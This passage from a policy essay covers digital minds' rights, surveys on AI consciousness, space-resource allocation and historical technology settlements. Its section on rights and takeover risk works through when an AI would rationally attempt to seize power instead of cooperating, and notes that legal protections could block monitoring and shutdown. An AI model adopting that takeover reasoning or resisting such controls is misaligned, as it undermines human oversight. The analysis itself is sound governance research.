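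Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, people must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. Their two papers describe several ways to do so.

One option is to make all copies of a mind share a single vote. Someone who made 999 copies of themselves would then gain no political power, because all 1,000 minds would have one vote between them. This works well for copies made last week, but much less well for copies that have lived apart for thirty years and now disagree. A company could also evade the rule by making a million slightly different minds instead of exact duplicates.

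Another option is to limit reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. Permits would protect both elections and the welfare budget, while bonds would protect only the budget, since a billionaire could afford to post many of them. If the law let the 1,000 copies increase by only 2% a year, they would take about 465 years to reach 10 million.

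Any such limit requires inspectors who can find illegal copies on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind, which would report whether a crime was taking place and then forget everything else. That might preserve privacy, but anyone who secretly controlled the inspectors would have access to nearly everything. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, which would remove much of the motive for making them but would also punish the copies for something their maker did.

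A more troubling option is to design digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. They might form a large, contented majority that never uses its votes against humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we would feel about parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal to existing institutions. In the later paper they add that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it.

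All these rules assume that someone can count digital minds. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that is one individual or a hundred. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it does not fit. This criticism is fair for any rule based on a headcount, but it applies less to a ban on cruelty, which can protect whatever is suffering without settling how many individuals it is.

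Property may be easier to share than votes. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to the digital minds that benefit most from them, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. If digital minds made the economy a million times as large, the humans' 0.01% would be a hundred times the size of today's whole economy, so the third split would give both groups nearly all they could want. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the hard part is stopping either group from later taking the other's share.

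### When digital minds might exist

Two surveys asked when computers might have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. Their median estimates are similar:

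| Chance that such a system exists | Specialists | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or 2025 | 4.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2030 (specialists) or 2034 (others) | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Caviola and Saad asked only about minds that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a human, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. None of the three groups has a tested method for detecting consciousness in a machine, so they may all be relying on the same guesses. The surveys do show that the possibility of digital minds is not a fringe concern.

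The specialists also estimated how quickly digital minds' total capacity for welfare would grow if the first digital mind was an AI created by 2040. Their median estimate was that it would match that of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten. Most thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad infer that people who want to help digital minds may have reason to focus on the period after AGI. This makes decisions about the rights of digital minds one of the better-supported candidates for a later hinge, although much of the work that affects that period could still happen beforehand.

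### Waiting for knowledge while habits form

The best reason to wait is that nobody knows which systems can suffer. The median respondent in each group of Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave only a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience. Asking the AI doesn't help much, because its maker can train it to give either answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that companies selling artificial friends profit if the AIs seem to have feelings, while companies selling artificial workers profit if the AIs deny having any.

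Early rights may also be hard to take back. If a government gave votes to 20 million digital minds and then discovered that they felt nothing, it would need their votes to reverse the decision. Property rights are easier to withdraw, but wealthy AIs could pay for lawyers and political campaigns to defend them.

However, the longer people wait to protect digital minds, the harder it becomes. Factory farming grew into a huge industry before most people thought about the welfare of chickens, and many who now condemn it still buy its products. An economy that ran on unprotected digital workers would be even harder to reform. In 1833, Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to end slavery in most of the British Empire. Abolition shows that people can undo such an industry, but that doing so becomes expensive once owners have a lot to lose.

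The harm from waiting would grow with the population. If the number of digital minds doubled every year, each extra year of delay would affect about as many years of life as all the earlier years combined. The public may not notice, since the specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed mostly expected people to underestimate how much digital minds could be benefited or harmed. The specialists thought that ten years after the first digital mind, about half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm and only 30% would favour civil rights.

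Not knowing whether AI systems are conscious is a strong reason not to give them the vote, but a weak reason to allow treatment that would be torture if they could feel it. Most people seem to accept that protection doesn't require certainty. The median AI researcher wanted to be 65% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident.

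### How rights could raise or lower the risk of takeover

Giving AIs rights could make it easier for them to take power from humans. An AI with a bank account and the right to sign contracts could legally rent computers and hire people. Legal protections could also hinder safety work. Developers monitor AIs, shut them down, edit their memories and change their preferences. A law against doing such things to a conscious being might forbid some of the methods that keep a dangerous system under control.

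An AI that can get some of what it wants lawfully has less reason to deceive people or seize power. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. If it gets nothing by cooperating, even a takeover with a 5% chance of success is worth attempting. If cooperating gets it a tenth of what a successful takeover would, a takeover is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 10%.

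But the property might also raise the AI's chance of a successful takeover. If the chance rose from 5% to 8%, the AI would still do better by cooperating. If it rose to 15%, the AI would attempt a takeover anyway, and would be three times as likely to succeed. So it matters a great deal whether AIs can spend what they own while they are still dangerous.

To get round this, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers could store copies of early AIs and compensate them once society no longer needed such strict safety measures. The AIs would have something to gain by cooperating but no money to spend on a takeover in the meantime. However, the AIs would have to believe the promise, which might be difficult if developers routinely misled them in tests.

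The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed were divided on whether work on AI safety and work on digital welfare would mostly conflict or help each other, and their median answer was the midpoint of the scale. Some methods would serve both aims. For example, tools for reading an AI's internal states might reveal a hidden plan or hidden distress.

### Laws and company policies in 2025 and 2026

American states have begun to legislate on AI rights, nearly always against them. At least nine have passed or considered laws that deny AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's governor signed one in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed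 April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. A Kentucky legislator proposed one in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

The sponsors are mostly worried about liability. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for a car crash, as Kiowa County Press reported in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. His aim is sensible, but a legislature can make companies liable for their products without taking a position on consciousness. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which was also pending in June, would go much further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*, barring them from owning property.

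A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that every such law closes the question permanently. But repeal needs a majority, and the digital minds with the most to gain from it could not vote or sue. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by giving these laws an expiry date and leaving out the claims about sentience.

Few AI companies have done much about the welfare of their models. Caviola and Saad report that Anthropic has published welfare assessments of a model and started a research programme on model welfare. As of 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no other frontier company that had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might arise on the current path. Dreksler and colleagues note that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" in 2025.

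### Which decisions can stay open

Whether to create digital minds is the hardest decision to leave open, because companies settle it by creating them. A temporary ban would keep it open, and only 8 of the 65 specialists who answered Caviola and Saad's question thought a moratorium until 2040 would be bad. But Caviola and Saad told them to ignore whether anyone could enforce it. Since nobody can tell which systems are conscious, a ban on conscious AI might have to cover most advanced AI. Computing power would also accumulate during the ban, so digital minds might arrive suddenly and in vast numbers when it ended. Limiting how fast companies may increase the number of systems most likely to be conscious seems more practical, and would let people learn from a small population first.

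Society can start protecting digital minds early and revise the protections later. Bostrom and Shulman propose that developers permanently store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced AIs, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the cost of running them on this might be reasonable. People could then later revive an AI that had deserved better. Storage can't undo suffering, so rules against the treatment most likely to cause it would also be needed. If the AIs turned out to have felt nothing, developers would have wasted some money and could stop. Donors have good reason to fund this work now, since nobody can store an AI after its developer has deleted it.

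Voting rights can be delayed the longest, because a government can always grant them later but may never again have a majority for taking them back if it grants them too soon. Delay would still wrong any digital minds that deserved a vote, and the number wronged would grow each year. The case for delay therefore depends on protecting them in the meantime and on keeping a permanent exclusion out of any constitution that AIs will enforce. Property rights fall in between. A trust could hold an AI's earnings until the danger of takeover had passed, so people could postpone deciding whether the AI should control the money without first deciding that it was owed nothing.

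## The allocation of space resources

Whatever rights people and digital minds end up with, what they can do will depend on the energy and materials they own, nearly all of which are beyond Earth. Two separate decisions will determine who gets these resources. The first is how to allocate those of the Solar System, which a country or company could begin to exploit on a large scale soon after AGI. The second is how to allocate those of other star systems, which hold almost all the rest.

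### The energy and materials of the Solar System

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as "around two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Energy use could therefore grow 10,000-fold on that sunlight alone, and another two-billion-fold if people captured the rest. Asteroids, moons and other planets also hold far more of many materials that are scarce on Earth.

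A short technical lead might be enough to take most space resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, describes hypothetical machines that mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the material and use the power to mine more. In its model, the area of the collectors roughly triples every year, growing about 80-fold in four years. If one company invested $500 million at the start, a rival that began four years later would need $40 billion to catch up.

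Suppose two countries make equal investments a year apart, and both triple their collectors every year until there is no room for more. The leader always has three times as many collectors as the follower, so it ends up with 75% of the total. A two-year lead would give it 90%, and a four-year lead nearly 99%. The leader gains this share without attacking anyone, and the follower may be much richer than before. But the follower can't catch up by copying the leader's technology, because the leader already occupies the best places to use it.

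Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the Solar System's resources. If collectors tripled every year, the country would need a head start of about 20 months. If all countries started together, it would get only 60%, but even that would matter, because a share claimed while the country is ahead in technology can become permanent. Without space resources, the leader eventually runs out of things to invent and the others catch up.

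*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with Russia, which used better military technology to grow from a regional power in the mid-1500s into an empire by 1900. Despite two revolutions and the collapse of the Soviet Union, Russia still owes much of its power to the land it gained. The paper's figure of a 50-fold increase in territory fits a start in the 1460s, but by the usual estimates the increase from the 1530s was about eightfold.

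The Russian example is better evidence that territory lasts than that it brings dominance. Russia has over a tenth of the world's land but produces only about 2% of the world's output, because skilled workers and machines have mattered more than land. If robots could build more robots, energy and materials would limit growth instead, and an asteroid belt might be worth far more to its owner than Siberia has been to Russia.

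Readers of the EA Forum post doubted that anyone would get such a lead. One argued that any country able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and would know better than to wait a year. Another compared today's space companies to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a gigafactory, and thought that closing the gap would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme and be impossible to hide. The post gives only about a 20% chance that someone could conceal the early stages. These are good reasons not to expect a surprise from a small mining company, but they are less reassuring about the country that leads in AI, because its rivals might see exactly what it was doing and still need two years to copy it.

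Those rivals could use force while they still had the means, and would be more likely to if the leader was clearly breaking international law. The leader might try to stop them from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether it could do this by filling orbits with debris. A summary, Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, points out that tougher shielding could protect rockets, though it would add a large but manageable amount of weight. In the LessWrong discussion *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, the author called deliberate debris "much less of a big deal" than it had first seemed. There may be better ways to block launches, since armed forces have probably long studied how to shoot down missiles as they take off.

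### The energy needed to reach other galaxies

About 10 billion galaxies are close enough to reach, each with around 100 billion stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Sun produces enough energy in less than a minute to send a one-kilogram probe to every one of those galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and γ, which grows with speed, is about 7.1 at 99% of light speed. Each probe therefore needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, and 10 billion probes need 5.5 × 10²⁷. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so it produces that much in about 14 seconds. Humanity would take about nine million years to use that much energy at today's rate.

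This is the minimum energy needed to accelerate the probes, but they also have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that a ship that can't count on help at its destination must carry its own braking fuel, which adds to the mass that must be accelerated. For a rocket with an exhaust speed of half the speed of light, each kilogram that arrives would need about 200 kilograms at launch. The total energy rises to about 47 minutes of the Sun's output, or a little over three days if settlers sent a hundred probes to each galaxy in case dust destroyed most of them.

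The probe's mass is a much larger uncertainty. A one-kilogram probe would have to carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industry from local materials, and nobody knows whether that is possible. If each probe had to weigh a thousand tonnes, sending one to every galaxy and stopping it there would take about 90 years of the Sun's entire energy output. Settlers could still do it by sending a few probes to nearby stars and building the rest there.

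Even the least demanding version requires far more power than anyone has on Earth, so the Solar System's owners would have a great advantage in the second decision. According to the EA Forum post, a rival without such power would struggle to reach even Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in much less than a century. If the rival used lasers to push its probe and later to slow it down, whoever dominated the Solar System could block the slowing laser, and the probe would fly straight past. The post's rough guess is that the long-term future is about 70% determined by competition on Earth, 30% by competition for the Sun's energy, and hardly at all by the race to the stars.

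That last guess seems too low. If several countries shared the Solar System, none could dictate who settled the galaxy, and they would still have to divide the galaxy between them. How long that division lasted would depend on whether owners could defend their shares.

### Whether the first owners could keep what they took

Defence dominance means holding territory is much easier than taking it. If star systems are defence-dominant, their first owners can keep them for as long as they like. They might sell some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

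The best-known argument for defence dominance comes from an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, which Wiblin explains in a talk for 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies whose civilisations have invented everything useful, and considers three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers arrive without warning, and a whole galaxy's lasers firing together could blow a planet apart almost instantly. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that has moved unpredictably in the meantime will probably survive.
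- Missiles close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. However, one travelling at 90% of light speed could give the defender about 250,000 years' warning, and a small push would make it miss. Pushing it aside takes much less energy than launching it.
- Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them visible for thousands of years, and then have to fight an enemy with all its industry close by.

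This argument rests on known physics rather than evidence from any actual war, and it depends heavily on the distances involved. Alpha Centauri is only 4.4 light years away, so a missile travelling from there at 90% of light speed would give at most six months' warning, and one at 99% about 16 days. The EA Forum post still favours the defender in wars between star systems, who by the author's personal estimate would need only about a fifth of the attacker's energy. The defender could surround the system with dust to absorb the first shots, and could rebuild before the attacker learned whether the attack had worked.

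Defence would probably be much weaker just after settlers reached a star. The post suggests that attackers would have the advantage for perhaps the first 20 years, before the settlers had built much. A second group arriving during that time might take the system from the first. There is even less reason to expect defence dominance inside the Solar System, where targets are minutes or hours away at light speed. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that current advances in weapons, moving and supplying spacecraft, and tracking objects in space all help attackers. The first owners of the Solar System would therefore have to rely on their greater wealth, or on a treaty, to keep what they had.

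*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review, finds nine problems with Millidge's argument, including an error of ten orders of magnitude in how much laser beams spread, but accepts that the main conclusion may still hold. Spreading mostly weakens the attacker, who would need a mirror, or an array acting as one, roughly a million kilometres across to focus visible light on an Earth-sized target in a neighbouring galaxy.

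Defence dominance could fail in several other ways. A civilisation that kept its industry in fixed structures around its stars, which Wiblin says is more energy-efficient, would be easy to hit. An attacker who wanted only to destroy might not care how many resources the attack used. Self-replicating machines could get past the defences and build weapons inside them, and new physics might make distance irrelevant. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until somebody invented a way round them. Strong outer defences also wouldn't protect a ruler from a coup.

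Defence dominance could prevent many wars, but it would also make it very hard to stop an owner from doing something terrible. If someone used a distant star system to create billions of suffering minds, the neighbours might know about it and be unable to intervene. Any limits on what owners may do would therefore have to be set before the owners left, for instance by building them into the goals of the AIs aboard their probes.

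### Four ways to divide the stars

The first allocation might follow one of four broad rules:

| Rule | Whom it favours | How it carries today's inequality forward |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever has the best rockets and AI at the time | A temporary lead becomes permanent ownership |
| Auction | The richest people, companies and states | Wealth on Earth buys a similar or larger share of space |
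| Equal shares | People who would otherwise get nothing | Only through later sales, if owners can sell |
| Agreement among value systems | Views with many or powerful supporters at the time | The balance of opinion or power becomes permanent |

In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought expects "seizers keepers" by default, because it is the only rule that applies if nobody agrees on anything. Defenders of the rule could say that it rewards those who take the risks. Rewarding risk is a reasonable way to encourage a few mining ventures, but a very poor reason to give one company permanent ownership of a galaxy.

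An auction can make inequality worse, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose one person has 91 units of wealth and nine others have one each. If everyone keeps 0.9 units to live on, the rich person can bid 90.1 and the other nine can bid only 0.9 in total, so the rich person gets 99% of the stars. Dividing the proceeds equally would make the other nine much richer, but they would still have little say over what happened in space. An auction would also reward people who had saved money for it more directly than any other rule would.

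With equal shares, everyone alive today could have about 12 of the Milky Way's stars and another whole galaxy. But it is hard to decide who counts as "everyone". A trillion digital minds with equal claims would reduce each share of the Milky Way to a tenth of a star, and people could multiply their claims by copying minds, as they could with votes. Later generations would get only what their predecessors left them. People might also sell too early. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers acquired a large part of the country's industry. A ban on selling stars for the first few decades would reduce this danger.

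The fourth rule would rely on the trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, between people who care about life near home and people who care about distant resources. If each group were half of humanity, an equal split of everything would give each 50% of what it wants, while the trade would give both nearly all of it. This rule looks like the best of the four if the parties bargain honestly and without threats. But it would preserve the moral opinions of whoever took part. If Europeans had divided the stars this way in 1600, supporters of slavery would have received a large share.

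### When the decisions fall, and a ban on early probes

The EA Forum post suggests that a country or company could start building a large swarm of solar collectors between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives, but describes this as a personal opinion. Interstellar probes could follow soon afterwards. Forethought expects that widespread settlement may begin only a few years after politicians start taking it seriously.

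Forethought's suggestions include an agreement that would take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such an agreement would be easier to sign now, when it would restrict nobody. But if the space economy tripled every year while Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1% to 100% in just over four years. Governments would need to write the detailed rules before the threshold is reached, because negotiating them could easily take more than four years.

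*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes an agreement banning settlement probes beyond the Solar System, either for a time or unless they have widespread approval. People could then use superintelligent advice to decide how to divide the stars before anyone took them. Forethought would allow missions that inspectors had verified as scientific.

Such a delay would directly lose only a tiny share of the resources within reach. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies. Light leaving now can eventually reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by about one light year, and the reachable volume by about one part in 5.5 billion. Out of 10 billion galaxies, that is about two a year, or 200 in a century. A century's delay would make up for this loss if it made the future even one fifty-millionth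 better. Stars would also burn some fuel that could have been used, but that loss is small too.

A ban on using the Solar System's resources would be much harder to justify and maintain. It would deny people now alive an enormous increase in wealth, so they would have strong reasons to break it. Limits on how much any one country could take seem more realistic.

The main difficulty with a ban on probes is enforcement. If somebody launched a probe at 99% of light speed and the enforcers fired a laser at it a year later, the beam would take 99 years to catch up. They would have to stop the launch instead, but a launch would be hard to hide. Accelerating a single kilogram to that speed over one day would take about a third of the power the world now uses, so inspectors could watch for very large lasers and launchers.

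Slow probes would need far less energy. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 1% of light speed takes only about the energy released by a kiloton of TNT, but the probe would take some 440 years to reach Alpha Centauri. If the ban ended after a century, lawful probes could overtake the illegal one and arrive more than 300 years earlier. A short ban is therefore fairly safe from slow illegal probes, but a ban lasting a thousand years would need much closer surveillance.

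Who does the enforcing also matters. A single power able to stop every launch in the Solar System could exempt its own probes and settle the galaxy alone. Several powers that inspected one another's launchers would be safer, which is another reason to prevent one country or company from taking most of the Sun's energy first.

### Space law in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, prohibits nations from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by occupying them or in any other way. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but it does not clearly settle whether a company may own what it digs up.

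A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Russia has criticised this approach. Japanese and American missions have already brought back asteroid samples and kept them with little objection.

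These laws were written with small mining operations in mind, and they set no limit on how much a company may take. The EA Forum post concludes that building a swarm of collectors large enough to dominate the Solar System would be legal today, since each step has a precedent. Operators could put collectors in orbit without claiming any celestial body, yet whoever built closest to the Sun could shade everyone else's collectors.

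Countries are negotiating at the United Nations, where a working group circulated the *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) in March 2025. According to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), countries broadly agreed that the Outer Space Treaty applies and that nations may not appropriate celestial bodies. They agreed less on the wording. In *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA*, Freeland and Ahmed marked in blue the additions that members had proposed but not yet discussed in detail.

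According to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), the group's chair and vice-chair were to produce a consolidated draft by early September this year. Members planned up to six extra meetings, starting on 24 September, aiming to reach consensus by 2027. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expected major new agreements by the same date. But the group's recommended principles would not be binding, and no binding treaty on space resources is in sight.

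Even non-binding principles could become the starting point for a later treaty. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that now could be an unusually influential time to work out rules for property in space. Forethought proposes that any new agreement include a clause requiring international consent for travel beyond the Solar System or ownership of anything there. Diplomats might accept the clause without much argument today because it seems irrelevant, but a company with a probe ready to launch will have strong reason to fight it.

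## Technologies whose later settlement mattered more than their arrival

People have often had to decide who would benefit from a powerful technology, sometimes within two years of its arrival and sometimes two centuries later. If later hinges are common, there should be past cases where this settlement shaped the world at least as much as the invention did.

To compare these cases fairly, we need to know when each technology arrived, when people settled the rules for it, what those rules were, what else they could have agreed on, how long the result lasted, and who could take part in the settlement. The alternatives matter most, because if every agreement people could realistically have reached would have led to much the same result, the settlement decided little.

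| Technology | Arrival | Settlement | Years between | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First test, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | In force since 1970 |
| Industrial machinery | Spinning machines, 1770s | Factory law, unions and the vote, 1833–1884 | About 60–110 | Still in force, much amended |
| Printing | Gutenberg's Bible, about 1455 | Peace of Westphalia, 1648 | About 190 | Until 1806 |
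| Printing | Gutenberg's Bible, about 1455 | English copyright statute, 1710 | About 255 | Principle still in force |
| Ocean-going ships | Columbus's first crossing, 1492 | Treaty of Tordesillas, 1494 | 2 | Until 1750, on paper |

The dates of arrival are partly a matter of choice, since most of these technologies developed over decades.

### The failure to control nuclear weapons in 1946

In March 1946, seven months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a State Department committee proposed that the United States give up its nuclear monopoly. An authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

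Bernard Baruch, the financier who was President Truman's chosen negotiator, made the plan tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Soviet Union replied that everyone should destroy their bombs within three months and that the veto should stay. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

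Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were more than enough causes for the Baruch Plan to fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which sites to bomb. Any sequence of steps favoured one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

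The Americans were also overconfident. One of their war plans assumed that they would probably keep their nuclear monopoly until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Rivals may agree to share when neither knows who will win, but that bargain may fail if the leader thinks it knows, as the United States did in 1946.

Much depended on the outcome, since the superpowers went from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. But Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, which would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. By MacAskill's measure, 1946 may therefore have been much less influential than the stakes suggest.

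Acting earlier was not obviously better. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. Katja Grace found that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, as cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works.

### The treaty that closed the nuclear club

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed in 1958 that no more countries should acquire nuclear weapons. Ten years later, governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, while the five promise only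 to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each of the five can block an amendment once it has joined.

If the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been negotiated at a different time, it would have recognized a different set of nuclear states. China first tested a bomb in October 1964. Before that, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been willing to tolerate nuclear sharing within NATO if a treaty kept China from getting the bomb, but Poland and East Germany blocked the deal, as the historian Hunt recounts in *The Nuclear Club*. India tested a device in 1974, so a treaty negotiated a decade later than the actual one might have had to recognize India as a nuclear state. Mexico wanted terms closer to those of the treaty that had just banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and did not divide its members into two classes.

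The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they needed votes in the UN General Assembly, where developing countries had a two-thirds majority. These countries secured a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many small ones also liked that the treaty would restrain their larger neighbours. India's delegate said in 1967 that his government could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid" but not one that held back its economic development, and India never joined. China called the treaty a new type of colonialism, but joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

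In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Hunt's count, the number has risen by only four since 1968. The treaty isn't the only reason, because the United States also protected its allies and used sanctions, sabotage and force against countries it suspected. The treaty is also under strain. This year its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did in 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), and this year's talks broke down over Iran. The treaty still binds all 191 members, which extended it indefinitely in 1995.

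Hatz reports one explanation for why the superpowers agreed in 1968 but not in 1946: by 1968 each could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop anyone else from gaining that ability. The settlement came after their interests had become clear, and it suited them both. AI may never reach that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which extra AI stops being useful.

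### The UN Charter

Fifty nations signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the five permanent members of the Security Council didn't get their seats for having nuclear weapons. But since 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat, they have been the same five states as the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*Research note on the UN Charter*, a tentative study by van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought based on 20 hours of work, partly supports the idea that the UN's founders could agree only because the Cold War had not yet hardened their interests. van der Merwe and Hadshar think the veto was close to inevitable, because the US Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would then have needed one too. But France's permanent seat, which it still has 81 years later, was highly contingent. Churchill wanted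 another European power to balance American influence, and France had to be persuaded to accept. In 1945 the great powers had firm views about their own vetoes but were still flexible about who else should have one.

The note is also good evidence for preparing early. An American official, Leo Pasvolsky, began planning in 1939, and from 1942 his subcommittee met 45 times in nine months. By the end of 1943, the Americans had a draft with all the basic features of the Charter. This draft became the starting point for the main negotiations in 1944, largely because it was far more complete than anyone else's. Most of the countries at San Francisco in 1945 were therefore discussing a text whose main terms the great powers had already agreed on.

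Private groups also helped. The State Department based its proposal on one commission's report, and the Woodrow Wilson Foundation nearly went bankrupt posting 318,000 free copies of the 1944 draft. At San Francisco, such groups won a reference to education, a human rights commission and a formal role for non-governmental organisations. They had no success on security or the veto, and the State Department had not invited those that wanted a world government.

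Members have amended the UN Charter only five times, each time to make room for a larger membership. They had planned a conference for 1955 to consider wider changes, but it never met. A review clause in a post-AGI agreement could fail the same way, because a review that somebody has to convene may never happen. An expiry date would force a decision, but an expiry date in 1955 might have ended the UN altogether.

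### Industrial machinery

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn created so much work for handloom weavers that they prospered for about twenty years. Then factories adopted power looms, and *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he had changed his mind by 1821.

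Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers benefit from machines only if the technology creates new tasks for people or enough extra work elsewhere, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Neither condition held for weavers in the 1810s. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the government stopped workers from bargaining collectively. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force.

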